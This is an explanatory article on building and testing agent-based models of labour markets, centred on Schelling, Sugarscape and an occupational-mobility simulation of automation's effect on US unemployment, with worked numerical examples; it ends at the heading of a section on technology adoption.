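# Agent-based models of labour markets and technology diffusion: how to build them, test them and apply them to generative AI

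## What an agent-based model is and when to use one

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individual decision-makers, such as workers, firms or households, each of which follows its own rules and affects some of the others. The modeller calculates totals, such as the unemployment rate or the share of firms that use a new machine, by adding up what the individuals have done, without writing an equation for the whole. Ecologists call the technique individual-based modelling, and computer scientists speak of multi-agent systems. Economists have used it to study subjects from stock-market swings to the growth of firms, and Axtell and Farmer (2025) survey some sixty years of that work in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*.

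An agent is one simulated individual, and the program keeps a record of its characteristics. A worker's record might include an occupation, a wage and the number of weeks without a job. A rule determines what the agent does, given its record and what it can observe. Axtell and Farmer's examples of rules range from the very general (seek greater utility) to the very specific (cut prices by 5% if stocks exceed a target). In some recent models the rule is a query to a large language model, which makes the simulated person a language-model agent. Agents interact when one agent's action changes another's situation. For example, a worker who takes a vacancy makes it unavailable to everyone else.

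A time step is one round of the simulation, in which the agents get their chance to act. The order in which they act within a step can decide the result. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, gives an example from game theory. Nowak and May had found that cooperation survives among players on a grid who all revise their choices at the same time. When Huberman and Glance let the players revise at different times, cooperation died out.

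Finally, an emergent result is an aggregate pattern that arises from the agents' interaction and is not written into any agent's rules. The best-known example can be worked through without a computer.

### Schelling's segregation model

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) scattered 138 pieces of two kinds at random over a board of 13 by 16 squares, leaving 70 squares empty. A piece's neighbours are the pieces on the eight squares around it. A piece stays if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where this condition is met. Schelling moved the pieces by hand, one after another, until all of them met the condition.

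On the random board, 43 of the 138 pieces did not meet the condition. Pieces of the same kind made up 53% of neighbours for one kind and 46% for the other, so the board was close to evenly mixed. When the moves stopped, those shares were about 83% and 80%, and the number of pieces with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved the pieces in a different order from the same starting board, they separated even more sharply, so the order changed the details of the outcome but not the general pattern.

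The rule does not require this separation, since a checkerboard, ignoring the empty squares, would give every piece exactly half its neighbours of its own kind and leave everyone content. Separation arises because each move changes other neighbourhoods. A piece that moves takes a like neighbour away from those it leaves and becomes an unlike neighbour to some of those it joins, so pieces that were content now have to move too. Schelling found that separation climbs steeply as the share of like neighbours each piece demands rises from about 35% to 50%, which nobody could tell from the rule alone. When pieces demanded about one-third, like neighbours ended up outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1, compared with more than 4 to 1 when they demanded half.

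Most students now meet Schelling's model in a computer version whose results differ from his. In *Segregation*, which comes with the free agent-based modelling language NetLogo, agents that require 30% of their neighbours to be like them end up with 70% on average. In Schelling's own runs, a requirement of about one-third gave less than 60%. NetLogo's grid wraps round at its edges, users set how crowded it is, and agents wander until they find a suitable square, whereas Schelling's moved straight to the nearest one. "30% becomes 70%" is therefore a result of the NetLogo version rather than Schelling's own finding.

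### Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell extended the idea from one rule to a whole artificial society in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Their landscape, Sugarscape, is a grid on which each square holds sugar up to some capacity and regrows a fixed amount per time step. Each agent has a vision, which is how many squares away it can see, and a metabolism, which is how much sugar it burns per step. At each step the agent looks around, moves to the nearest free square with the most sugar, collects all of it and burns the amount set by its metabolism. An agent that runs out of sugar dies. *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, from the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science, describes a teaching version in which vision ranges from 1 to 6 squares, metabolism from 1 to 4 units and the starting stock of sugar from 5 to 25 units.

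Under these rules, a population of 400 agents shrinks and levels off near 250 in the replication in *Sugarscape*, a chapter of a Runestone Academy online textbook. That is how many agents the landscape can feed, an emergent result that no rule specifies.

For the experiment on wealth, Epstein and Axtell added a maximum age and replaced each agent that died with a new one, placed on a random free square with random attributes. In a replication with 250 agents by JuliaDynamics, a group that maintains open-source simulation software, the sugar regrows first, then all agents move in random order, and then the replacements arrive. Wealth, the sugar an agent has stored, starts out fairly evenly spread and ends up highly skewed. In a second Runestone chapter, *Wealth Inequality*, the distribution settles after about 200 steps with a median near 20 units, a 75th percentile near 40 and a richest agent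 above 150. Epstein and Axtell got skewed wealth for a wide range of settings. Income, which they defined as the sugar an agent gathers in a step minus what it burns, was much less skewed. The agents above the mean wealth tended to combine long sight with a low metabolism, a modest advantage per step that adds up over a long life.

Because every rule is a piece of code, a researcher can also remove one and see what changes. Epstein describes a version in which agents reproduce and pass on their vision genetically. Average vision rises over the generations because agents that see further find more sugar. When he and Axtell let parents leave their sugar to their children, average vision rose less, because the heirs of rich agents survived despite poor eyesight. Two runs could differ by chance, so Epstein recommends making many runs with and without the rule and comparing the two sets of outcomes.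 An economist would test the effect of a retraining subsidy in a simulated labour market the same way.

### What growing a pattern explains

Epstein's 1999 article gives the standard account of what we learn about real wealth when simulated sugar-eaters on a grid end up unequal. He calls the approach generative social science, taking the word "generative" from Chomsky's linguistics; it has nothing to do with generative AI. On this view, explaining a regularity in society means showing how individuals who act on local information could have produced it. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Epstein grants that proving some state is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, explains why that state lasts once people are in it, but the proof leaves open how they got there.

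By this motto, a set of rules that fails to produce a pattern cannot explain it, but a set that does produce it is only, in Epstein's words, a "candidate explanation", and perhaps a weak one. His example is a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how plants grow. Growing a pattern shows that the rules are sufficient to produce it, but not that they are necessary. Axtell and Farmer state this precisely by calling each run a sufficiency theorem: if agents start in these states and behave in this way, then after so many interactions they will be in those states. The theorem holds even when the model uses chance, because the program generates its random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same run. It covers only that run, so a general claim requires many runs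 with different seeds.

Schelling's article shows that two different rules can each produce clustering. Under the original rule, each piece wanted at least half its neighbours to be of its own kind. In one variant, each piece instead sought three of its own kind among the eight surrounding squares and was indifferent to the other kind. On the variant's final board, just over 75% of neighbours were alike, and 38% of pieces had no unlike neighbour, compared with roughly 40% under the original rule. Someone who saw only the two final boards could not tell which preference had produced which, a problem modellers call equifinality. Epstein's remedy is to gather evidence about the individuals, for instance from laboratory experiments. In a model of work, that would mean evidence on how firms decide to buy a technology, or on which jobs displaced workers take.

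Showing that a mechanism can produce a pattern is also weak evidence of how much of the real pattern it accounts for. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and wrote that his own subject might rank only third behind them. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, praises the model's beauty but states more bluntly that it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation arose in America. Both judgements are compatible with everything Schelling demonstrated on his board.

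A candidate explanation is more credible if it reproduces a demanding target. A skewed distribution of wealth is easy to reproduce. Axtell's 1999 model of how firms form had to match three stylised facts, or broad regularities in data. Firm sizes follow a power law, with very many small firms and a few giants. Growth rates follow a particular sharply peaked distribution, and their spread shrinks with firm size at a measured rate. Far fewer sets of rules can match all three facts at once. A model's failures can also be informative. Epstein, Axtell and a group of archaeologists simulated the Anasazi households of an Arizona valley from 800 to 1300 AD, using a year-by-year reconstruction of soil, water and drought. The simulated population rose and fell at about the right dates and crashed around 1300, but some households always stayed, whereas the real ones all left. The valley could apparently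 still have fed people, which suggests a social cause that the model lacked.

An agent-based model can reproduce a pattern without being able to forecast it. Epstein notes that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when one will strike. Similarly, a model can explain how a technology spreads without predicting when half of all firms will have it.

### When the method pays

Most modellers still turn to Bonabeau's *Agent-Based Modeling* (2002), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for practical criteria on when to use an agent-based model. Bonabeau, a consultant who built such models for companies, claims that the method captures emergent phenomena, describes a system in the terms that the people inside it would use, and is flexible, since a modeller can add agents or make them more sophisticated without starting again. He regards the first benefit as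 the source of the other two.

His party game shows why intuition is a poor substitute. Everyone in a room picks two other people, A and B, and tries to keep A between themselves and B. The crowd keeps milling around. If each person instead tries to stand between A and B, everyone clusters tightly together almost at once. He also cites a simulation by Helbing and colleagues of 200 people fleeing through a single door. With nothing in front of the door, 44 had escaped after 45 seconds and 5 were injured. With a column slightly off-centre about a metre in front of it, 72 had escaped in the same time and nobody was injured.

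The method is worth its cost, in Bonabeau's account, when individual behaviour has features that equations for averages smooth away. Labour markets and technology have most of them:

- Thresholds: a firm may ignore a tool until a third of its competitors have it and then buy at once.
- Memory: a worker's chance of a job may depend on how long the last search took.
- Uneven contacts: a bookkeeper can move into some occupations and not into others, so it matters who stands next to whom on the map of jobs.
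- Amplified fluctuations: a small early lead for one product can grow until it settles the outcome.

He also considers the method suitable when experts will have to judge the model, since people can recognise their own activities in it more easily than in a differential equation, and when the right level of detail is unknown at the start. He lists diffusion of innovations as one of the method's four main fields of application.

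Agent-based models are easy to program but hard to think through, and Bonabeau blames that combination for much misuse. Human agents' irrational behaviour, subjective choices and complicated psychology are also difficult to quantify, calibrate and sometimes even justify. He thinks there is often no other way to study such systems, but he concludes that nobody should base a decision on the exact numbers from a simulation whose inputs support only a qualitative reading. For example, if the modeller guessed the firms' rules in a model of AI adoption, the results can suggest whether a subsidy speeds or slows adoption, and perhaps why, but not by how many percentage points.

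### The alternatives in labour economics

Economists who study automation usually reach first for an equilibrium model of tasks, of the kind that Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo developed. Production consists of many tasks, and firms give each one to people or to machines, whichever does it more cheaply. Wages then adjust until firms want to hire exactly the workers there are. In the simplest version firms spend equal amounts on all tasks, and labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people perform. The wage is then

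w = (1 − I) × Y / L

where I is the share of tasks done by machines, Y is output and L is the number of workers. Suppose machines go from 40% of tasks to 45%. Labour's share falls from 60% to 55%, and the wage rises only if output grows by more than 9.1%, because 0.60 / 0.55 = 1.091. One line of algebra sets the loss of tasks against the gain in productivity, and every step is open to inspection. An agent-based model that gave the same answer would be a worse tool for this question.

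In the simple task model, everyone has a job before and after the change, and the new allocation arrives without delay. Leaving out the transition can matter a great deal, because it can be very long. Epstein reports a bargaining model in which he, Axtell and Peyton Young proved that a fair division between groups is the most likely outcome in the long run. In their simulations, the time needed to reach it grows exponentially with both the number of agents and the length of their memory, and is already immense for 100 agents who remember ten rounds.

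Search-and-matching models, for which Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics, put unemployment at the centre. Workers and vacancies take time to find each other, and a matching function gives the number of hires per month from the number of unemployed people and the number of vacancies. Firms post vacancies as long as a filled job is worth the cost of filling it, and worker and firm bargain over the wage. If a share s of jobs ends each month and a share f of the unemployed finds work, unemployment settles at

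u = s / (s + f).

With s at 2% and f at 38%, the steady-state unemployment rate is 5%. If a new technology doubles s to 4% and f stays the same, unemployment rises towards 9.5%, closing 42% of the remaining gap each month and 96% of the original gap within six months. The approach also yields the Beveridge curve, the observed inverse relation between unemployment and vacancies, and researchers can estimate its few parameters from published statistics. For questions about unemployment benefits or the business cycle, it is usually a better choice than an agent-based model.

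When workers differ, using their average job-finding rate can give the wrong unemployment rate. Suppose half of them find jobs at 38% a month and the other half, whose occupation is in decline, at 8%. With s at 2%, the two groups settle at 5% and 20% unemployment, or 12.5% overall. A modeller who used the average finding rate of 23% for everyone would get 8%. Splitting the model into two markets easily fixes this. But with several hundred occupations, and with workers' chances in each depending on who else has just been displaced into it, the model can't be solved on paper, and the natural approach is to simulate the workers one by one.

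Economists have built task models with unemployment and search models with many occupations, so the boundaries between these types of model are not fixed. Agents in equilibrium models choose on the basis of goals and constraints, so their behaviour changes when a policy changes the constraints. Simulations do not easily match this advantage. An agent whose rule is "apply for the three nearest vacancies" will keep doing so after a reform that would lead real people to stop. Robert Lucas raised this objection in 1976 against models built on past statistical regularities, and it also applies to fixed rules of thumb. An agent-based model is the stronger choice when the question is how the labour market adjusts, how long that takes or who loses from it, and when there is evidence on how people behave during the adjustment.

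### The method's standing in economics

Despite these attractions, agent-based modelling has remained marginal in economics. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics*, a 2022 blog essay by an economist who has built such models, gives several reasons. Simulation gave sociologists and anthropologists their first chance to formalise their theories, whereas economics already had plenty of mathematics. *Growing Artificial Societies* was followed by more books and articles praising the method than useful models. Programming a model takes little training, so weak papers multiplied. The essayist refereed at least 100 in five years and could not say that any was good, but concedes that they were probably not the best in the field. The essayist gives most weight to economics' turn towards data. Journals came to prize measured causal effects, and agent-based models seldom yield predictions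 sharp enough to test that way. This is one person's experience, but the last point is hard to dismiss, because different mechanisms can produce the same outcome (equifinality).

Axtell and Farmer are more hopeful, as one would expect of two leading practitioners. They forecast growing use, thanks to faster computers and detailed records on individual people and firms, and they regard the method "as a complement rather than a substitute" for conventional models. Where the two compete, they expect evidence to show which is better, and they urge their colleagues to start collecting it, implicitly conceding that there is little so far. The open problems they list include forecasting and the curse of dimensionality, in which each added parameter multiplies the number of possible versions of a model. A model with ten parameters and ten plausible values for each has ten billion versions.

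The main issue in both the essay and the review is testing, which modellers divide into three kinds of work. Verification is checking that the program does what the model's description says, for instance that no simulated worker holds two jobs when the description allows only one. Calibration is choosing parameter values so that the model's output matches chosen data, such as last year's unemployment rate. Validation is testing whether the model represents the real system well enough for its stated purpose, and a close match to the calibration data is not enough to show that it does.

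## Modelling workers, vacancies and moves between occupations

A simulated labour market needs rules for who looks for work, where vacancies come from, how workers and vacancies meet, and whether wages respond. More detailed rules can bring the model closer to real hiring, but the modeller needs evidence for each behaviour they add.

The simplest search rule lets only unemployed people apply for jobs. This keeps the model small but leaves out much of the competition a displaced worker faces from people who already have jobs. Berryman (2025), in *An agent-based model of the labour market*, cites US survey research in which almost two-fifths of new jobs between 1994 and 2003 went to people moving straight from another job. In a later survey, about 20% of employed people had looked for a new job in the previous four weeks.

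Vacancies can come from simulated firms or from a target for labour demand that the modeller sets for each occupation. Simulating firms is necessary for studying how employers' decisions affect hiring, but the firms' rules need evidence on orders, costs and finances that few researchers can get for a whole economy. A target is much easier to supply and can represent any scenario, but labour demand then cannot respond to events inside the model, such as a shortage of applicants. Dueñas and Mandel (2026) take a middle course in *Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition*, using one firm to represent each industry in each country. Each firm's demand for labour follows from what households and other industries buy from it.

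A modeller can match workers with vacancies by using the matching function from search-and-matching models, which is easy to estimate, or by simulating each application. Simulating applications produces crowding without a separate assumption, because several people may apply for the same vacancy while another gets no applicants. It also lets workers and firms turn each other down for reasons other than pay. *Work-From-Home Preferences in Labour Market Matching* (Rodriguez Ureta and Barton, 2026) simulates an IT sector whose workers care about remote work. These preferences hardly changed average wages, but firms that accommodated them recruited more easily.

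Fixing wages makes sense when the aim is to isolate the mismatch between the jobs people can do and the jobs on offer. It also means the modeller doesn't need data on pay and vacancies for every occupation. But higher pay helps draw people into occupations that are short of staff, so a model with fixed wages probably overstates how long shortages last.

### The occupational mobility model

*Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of automation in the United States that is simple in almost every respect, which makes it a good example to examine in detail. Its agents are workers, each either employed or unemployed, and an unemployed worker belongs to the occupation of their last job. There are no firms. For each of 464 occupations, the model tracks the number of employed workers (e), unemployed workers (u) and vacancies (v). A time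 step lasts 6.75 weeks, and nobody can lose a job and find another within the same step.

Workers move along an occupational mobility network, a map of occupations whose links give the probability of moving from one to another. The team counted the moves that people reported in the US Current Population Survey between 2010 and 2017. If P_ij is the share of people leaving occupation i who went to occupation j, the network's weights are

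A_ii = r

A_ij = (1 − r) × P_ij, for two different occupations i and j

where r is the probability that someone who changes jobs stays in the same occupation. The team gave r the same value, 0.55, in every occupation, choosing it so that the model matched the share of workers who change occupation in a year. If 10% of the people who leave bookkeeping become payroll clerks, the weight on that link is 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045.

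These weights record completed moves, which depend on employers' choices as well as workers', but the model uses them to decide where people apply. Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues acknowledge this difference in the article's preprint, *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), but report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated moves and those in the data. The survey also drops people who move house. According to Berryman, about 10% of respondents to a related annual survey had moved house within the past year, and 15% of those had also changed occupation. As about 11% of that survey's respondents changed occupation in 2019, the network may miss roughly one occupational move in seven.

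### Separations and vacancies

At the start of each step, some workers lose their jobs and some vacancies open, partly at random and partly in response to demand. The random rates are the same in every occupation. Each employed worker has a probability δ_u = 0.016 of losing their job, and vacancies open at a rate of δ_v = 0.012 per employed worker.

The other part depends on a target, d†, the number of jobs that employers in the occupation want in total. The modeller sets it from outside. The program compares it with the jobs that exist, d = e + v, and adds an extra probability of separation or of a new vacancy:

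α_u = γ × max(0, d − d†) / e

α_v = γ × max(0, d† − d) / e

Here γ, set at 0.16, controls how fast the occupation adjusts. A worker can lose the job through random or demand-driven separation, so the probability of losing it is δ_u + α_u − δ_u α_u. The probability of a new vacancy has the same form.

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 employed workers and 20 vacancies, and its target falls to 900 jobs. Its 1,020 jobs exceed the target by 120, so α_u is 0.16 × 120 / 1,000 = 0.0192, and each worker's probability of losing the job rises from 1.6% to about 3.5%. About 35 people lose their jobs in that step. About 12 new vacancies also open, because vacancies open at random even in a shrinking occupation. The number of jobs falls by about 23, to 997, and the occupation approaches its target over many steps.

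### Applications and hiring

Each unemployed worker then sends one application. The probability that a worker from occupation i applies to occupation j is

q_ij = v_j A_ij / Σ_l v_l A_il

where the sum runs over all occupations l. People therefore apply where there are many vacancies and where workers like them have often gone before. An occupation with no vacancies gets no applications, and neither does one that nobody from i has ever entered.

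Within the chosen occupation, each applicant picks one vacancy at random. For each vacancy with applicants, the employer hires one of them at random. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare this to an urn problem, with vacancies as urns and applications as balls. Skills affect only where people apply, not who is hired from among the applicants.

The number of hires follows from elementary probability. If an occupation has v vacancies, a given applicant misses a given vacancy with probability 1 − 1/v. All s applicants miss it with probability (1 − 1/v)^s, which is close to e^(−s/v) when the numbers are large. The expected number of filled vacancies is therefore

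m = v × (1 − e^(−s/v))

Suppose 100 unemployed workers from occupation A can apply for 10 vacancies in A, 40 in B and 50 in C. Their mobility weights are 0.55 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.05 for C. Multiplying vacancies by weights gives 5.5, 16 and 2.5, which sum to 24, so 22.9% of the workers apply in A, 66.7% in B and 10.4% in C. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with equal weights, as if workers could move equally easily to any occupation.

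| Occupation | Vacancies | Weight | Applications | Hires | Applications, equal weights | Hires, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.55 | 22.9 | 9.0 | 10 | 6.3 |
| B | 40 | 0.40 | 66.7 | 32.4 | 40 | 25.3 |
| C | 50 | 0.05 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 50 | 31.6 |
| All | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 50.8 | 100 | 63.2 |

Even with equal weights and one vacancy for every worker, about 37 people stay unemployed because applicants do not know which vacancies the others have chosen. Limits on mobility leave about 12 more without a job and 41 of the 50 vacancies in C open, while B has five applicants for every three vacancies. The exact formula, without the exponential, gives 51.2 hires with these limits and 63.8 without them, so the exponential approximation is off by less than one hire even with numbers this small.

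If nobody else loses a job and no new vacancies open, the remaining workers apply again in the next step. Most of the open vacancies are now in C, so 36% of these workers apply there, up from 10%. About 23 find a job, which brings the total to 74, compared with 86 under equal weights. The application rule redirects workers towards vacancies that attracted few applicants, but it does so slowly if the link is weak.

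### Replacing the simulation with equations

Simulating every worker in a large economy takes a lot of computing time, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues replaced each random draw with its expected value. This leaves three equations per occupation, 1,392 in all, which update employment, unemployment and vacancies at each step. The expected number of people who move from occupation i to occupation j is the number of applications from i to j multiplied by the share of applications to j that succeed.

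The equations can replace the simulation because random differences between individuals average out in a large population. The team found this approximation accurate for a labour force of at least 1.4 million. In one of Berryman's test models, the equations ran more than 20 times faster than the simulation. In another, the standard error of the unemployment rate over ten simulated runs fell from 0.37 percentage points with 500 workers to 0.004 with 5 million. Small occupations remain noisy even in a large simulation. Berryman's US version starts with 901 employed fire inspectors, and their unemployment rate varies much more from run to run than that of the 24,266 medical assistants.

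A few equations can replace the simulation, which also shows how simple its agents are. Workers in the same occupation are identical, and their only decision is a weighted random draw. Berryman accepts that the model is agent-based only in a loose sense. The equations could no longer replace the simulation if workers differed in, say, age or savings.

The steady state can also be calculated by hand. Openings in each occupation then equal separations, so 0.012e + 0.988 × 0.16 × (d† − d) = 0.016e, and the number of jobs falls short of its target by 2.53% of employment. Across the whole economy the targets add up to the labour force, so this shortfall is also the difference between unemployment and vacancies. Without mobility limits, total hires are V × (1 − exp(−U/V)), where U and V are total unemployment and vacancies, and they must replace the 1.6% of employed workers who lose their jobs.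 Both conditions hold only when unemployment is 4.1% of the labour force and vacancies are 1.7%. The published unemployment rate for the model without mobility limits is also 4.1%, so anyone who reprograms the model can check their results against this figure. With the real network, unemployment is 5.3% and the same arithmetic puts vacancies at 2.9%, so limits on mobility add 1.2 percentage points to both.

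### Fitting the model to the Beveridge curve

Economists usually draw the Beveridge curve with the unemployment rate on the horizontal axis and the vacancy rate on the vertical. In a recession the economy moves down the curve, with fewer vacancies and more unemployment, and in a recovery it moves back up. After almost every US recession, however, unemployment has been higher at a given vacancy rate than during the downturn, so the path forms an anticlockwise loop. The whole curve can also shift outwards if it becomes harder to match workers with vacancies.

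Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used this curve to choose their parameters. They made total target demand follow a sine wave to imitate a business cycle. Then they adjusted the size of the wave, the two random rates δ_u and δ_v and the length of a time step until the model's path matched the US path from December 2007 to December 2018. They had no data for γ, so they set it at ten times δ_u. The results appear to be fairly insensitive to this choice.

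The fitted model moves down the curve in recessions and up it in recoveries, looping anticlockwise. It loops because vacancies reopen as soon as demand recovers, whereas unemployment falls only as applications succeed. Economists have usually read the outward movement after a recession as a sign that hiring has become less efficient, but the model produces it with no change in how hiring works during the cycle.

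The result supports the view that business cycles alone can cause the loop, but it is not evidence that they did so after 2009. The loop's direction depends on the fitted parameters. In the preprint, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that when they gradually lowered δ_u from 0.016 to 0.012 and raised δ_v from 0.012 to 0.016, the loop narrowed, reversed and widened again in the clockwise direction. Since they had chosen the original values to match the curve, the anticlockwise loop is partly a product of the fitting. In the published article, they acknowledge the risk of overfitting and describe a second calibration that does not use the Beveridge curve. It changes the exact estimates of automation's effect on employment, but not the overall assessment.

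### The automation experiment

For the automation experiment, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated how much of each occupation would disappear using probabilities from Frey and Osborne, who had asked experts whether 70 occupations could be automated and trained a machine-learning program on the answers to estimate a probability for 702. Such exposure scores estimate what a technology could do and do not forecast job losses. The team acknowledges this but, for simplicity, treats a probability of 0.72 as a loss of 72% of the occupation's working hours.

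They then assumed that everyone works shorter hours, so that the total number of jobs stays the same. For example, if two occupations have 50 workers each and automation shares of 80% and 20%, the remaining work is equivalent to 10 old jobs in the first and 40 in the second. Sharing that work among all 100 workers gives new targets of 20 and 80 jobs, with everyone working half their previous hours. An occupation therefore grows if its automation share is below the average for all jobs and shrinks if it is above. The targets follow an S-curve over 30 years, with most of the change happening in about ten.

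Although total demand for labour never falls in this scenario, unemployment rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7% before it declines. If workers could move freely between all occupations, it would rise only from 4.1% to 4.7%. Restricted mobility makes the temporary increase more than twice as large. Long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks out of work) rises from 2.1% to 2.6% of the labour force with the real network and stays close to 1.0% without mobility limits.

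The network matters even more for individual occupations. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have an automation probability of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by about 17% among pharmacy aides. Pharmacy aides can move fairly easily into growing occupations. Long-term unemployment also rises among childcare workers and electricians, whose automation probabilities are below 0.2, because workers displaced from other occupations compete for their jobs. The percentage changes in unemployment are relative to each occupation's previous rate, so a large change can still involve few people.

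Occupations with similar automation probabilities tend to be neighbours in the network, so many displaced workers can reach only other shrinking occupations. The team tested this explanation by randomly shuffling the probabilities across the network, and the results supported it. Adding links between occupations with similar work activities, to imitate retraining, reduced the damage.

The pattern of automation matters as much as its extent. When the team replaced Frey and Osborne's figures with scores by Brynjolfsson and colleagues for how suitable occupations are for machine learning, total unemployment hardly changed, because those scores are similar for most occupations and few jobs have to shift between them. Low-paid occupations suffered most from restricted mobility under Frey and Osborne's figures, but the other scores showed no significant relation with pay. A modeller who uses only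 one set of scores may therefore report results that are specific to those scores. The direction of the network effect seems much more reliable than the 6.7% figure, which also depends on the assumed pace of adoption and, as the team acknowledges, on the fitted parameters.

### What the model omits and how later work adds it

The model has no wages. It also has no geography, so a dispatcher in Ohio can take a vacancy in Texas as easily as one nearby. The set of occupations and the links between them never change. Total demand for labour is fixed, and when the team let it fall, the shock displaced more workers in every occupation.

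The fixed network limits how far ahead the model can project. Berryman notes that the US government revised its classification of occupations in 2010 and 2018, and infers that a network stays relevant for around ten years, but the automation scenario runs for 30. The 2026 experiments in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* simulate 464 occupations over about 78 years, with an automation shock after 30 years.

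Berryman's thesis adds several missing features, starting with employed workers who look for new jobs. Employed people far outnumber the unemployed, so if only 1% of employed workers apply in each step, the number of applicants grows by about 18%, and the unemployment rate is higher throughout the automation scenario. Part of the rise in unemployment probably comes from how the model treats the jobs these workers leave. An old job reopens only gradually, as the occupation climbs back to its target, whereas real employers often advertise for a replacement.

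Berryman also lets unemployed people send several applications per step. If employed workers are also competing for jobs, a second application lowers unemployment considerably, and each further one helps less. If only unemployed workers are competing, extra applications make no difference with the real network and can even raise unemployment slightly when mobility is unrestricted. This suggests that requiring benefit claimants to apply for more and more jobs could be counterproductive, but the evidence is weak because Berryman did not calibrate the new parameters to data and each worker sends all their applications to the same occupation.

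Adding fixed wages to the model makes workers more likely to apply to better-paid occupations but hardly changes total unemployment. When workers can move to any occupation, low-paid occupations do worse than they do without wages. With the real network, low-paid occupations that workers can enter from many others largely avoid this effect.

Adding geography requires a larger network, in which each node is an occupation in a particular region. Berryman built one for Brazil from records of formal employment contracts, which cover about 67% of the country's labour force, and found that most moves stay within a region. Two scenarios for 2018 to 2030 assume faster productivity growth, one in manufacturing and the other in agriculture. In the agricultural scenario, the average unemployment rate of farm, forestry and fishery workers is about 4 percentage points above the baseline, while the share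 of vacancies for professionals that stay open for at least six months rises by 2.7 points. In the state of Rondônia, for example, vacancies for systems technicians stay open because few people in connected occupations are available to apply. Berryman used the parameters fitted to the United States, so the sizes of these effects are rough and the pattern across occupations is more reliable.

The shift away from fossil fuels is the other main application. Bücker and colleagues, cited by Berryman, found a strong mismatch between the skills in the jobs created and destroyed by a rapid decarbonisation of the US power sector. In *Beyond Efficiency*, del Rio-Chanona, Frank and colleagues (2026) group this work with research on AI under labour-market resilience, and argue that such models are most useful while jobs are changing quickly.

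Dueñas and Mandel's model allows wages to change. It covers 163 industries in 49 countries and regions, and each industry has its own wage for workers of low, medium and high skill. An industry that pays a skill group less than the average for that group has a surplus of those workers. For example, an industry with 100 workers and a wage 10% below average has a surplus of 10. Surplus workers move towards better-paid industries with vacancies, at a speed that the modeller sets. When carbon prices rise and movement is slow, surplus workers accumulate in fossil energy and mining while low-carbon energy has vacancies it cannot fill. Faster movement reduces both the surplus and the unfilled vacancies.

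The weak point of Dueñas and Mandel's model is how it determines which industries workers can move between. They treat two industries as close if they buy similar inputs, and keep only links above a similarity threshold of 0.25. They chose this value so that even the sparsest country's network retains about 10% of the possible links, in line with German records of workers' moves between industries. But buying similar inputs is only a proxy for needing similar skills, and the data on actual moves affect only the number of links.

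Fair and Guerrero have gone furthest in removing the fixed network. In their model of the United Kingdom, the pattern of moves between occupations, industries and regions emerges from the behaviour of workers who care about wages, other income and consumption. The network can therefore change when a new technology alters the jobs on offer.

### Models with individual employers

None of the models built on the occupational network represents individual employers, so working for a good firm is the same as working for a failing one. Labour-flow networks map individual firms, linking two firms if workers have moved from one to the other. Guerrero and Axtell built such a network for a whole country, and with López they based a simulation on it in which people who lose their jobs look for work at firms linked to their last employer.

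A worker's chance of finding a job depends on how many firms their last employer is linked to. If one firm in ten is hiring at any time, a worker whose last employer has links to 3 firms finds at least one of them hiring with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With links to 20 firms, the probability is 88%. If 2% of jobs end in each period and every opening leads to a job, the steady-state formula s / (s + f) gives unemployment of 6.9% for workers with 3 links and 2.2% for those with 20, even if they are equally skilled. In the original model, too, workers stay unemployed longer when the firms around their former employer hire little. That model's steady state can be solved exactly. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had to give up the exact solution when they added vacancies and demand-driven separations.

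Studies of observed moves suggest that such networks reflect real patterns. Neffke, Otto and Weyh found that moves between industries are concentrated on a small set of links that stay stable over time. Nimczik grouped Austrian firms by the workers they exchange and found labour markets that are geographically clustered but do not necessarily follow administrative boundaries.

These models take firms as given, whereas in Axtell's 1999 model firms form when workers choose to work together. Each worker divides one unit of time between effort and leisure, and workers differ in how much they value income relative to leisure. A firm's output depends on its members' total effort, E. In the simplest version, output is E + E², so people produce more together than they would separately. The members share the output equally. From time to time, each worker compares staying in their current firm, joining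 an acquaintance's firm and starting a new one, and takes the best option.

Firms grow because people produce more by working together, and they shrink because sharing income equally gives each member a reason to work less. In a simple case, all workers are identical and care equally about income and leisure, so their satisfaction is the square root of income times leisure. A worker alone puts in an effort of 0.58 and reaches a satisfaction of 0.62. Two partners put in only 0.42 each but reach 0.67, because they produce more together. In a firm of five, effort falls to 0.24 each and satisfaction to 0.63. In a firm of six, satisfaction is 0.60, so everyone would be better off alone. In the full model, workers differ in how much they value income, so some firms grow far larger before their hardest-working members leave and the firms shrink.

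No firm lasts indefinitely, but the distribution of firm sizes becomes stable. It follows a power law close to the one in US data, where the number of firms with at least s workers is roughly proportional to 1/s, so firms with 100 or more workers are about a tenth as common as firms with 10 or more. This result is emergent, because no rule in the model uses firm size. On its own it is weak evidence for the mechanism, since firms that grow and shrink by random percentages can also produce a power law. The model also reproduces how likely firms are to survive. Axtell wanted to run it with 120 million workers, but for years computers were too slow. The model can simulate how the staff of a declining firm find other employers, but it has no occupations or regions, so it can't simulate whether their skills fit the jobs on offer.

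## Modelling how firms and workers adopt a new technology

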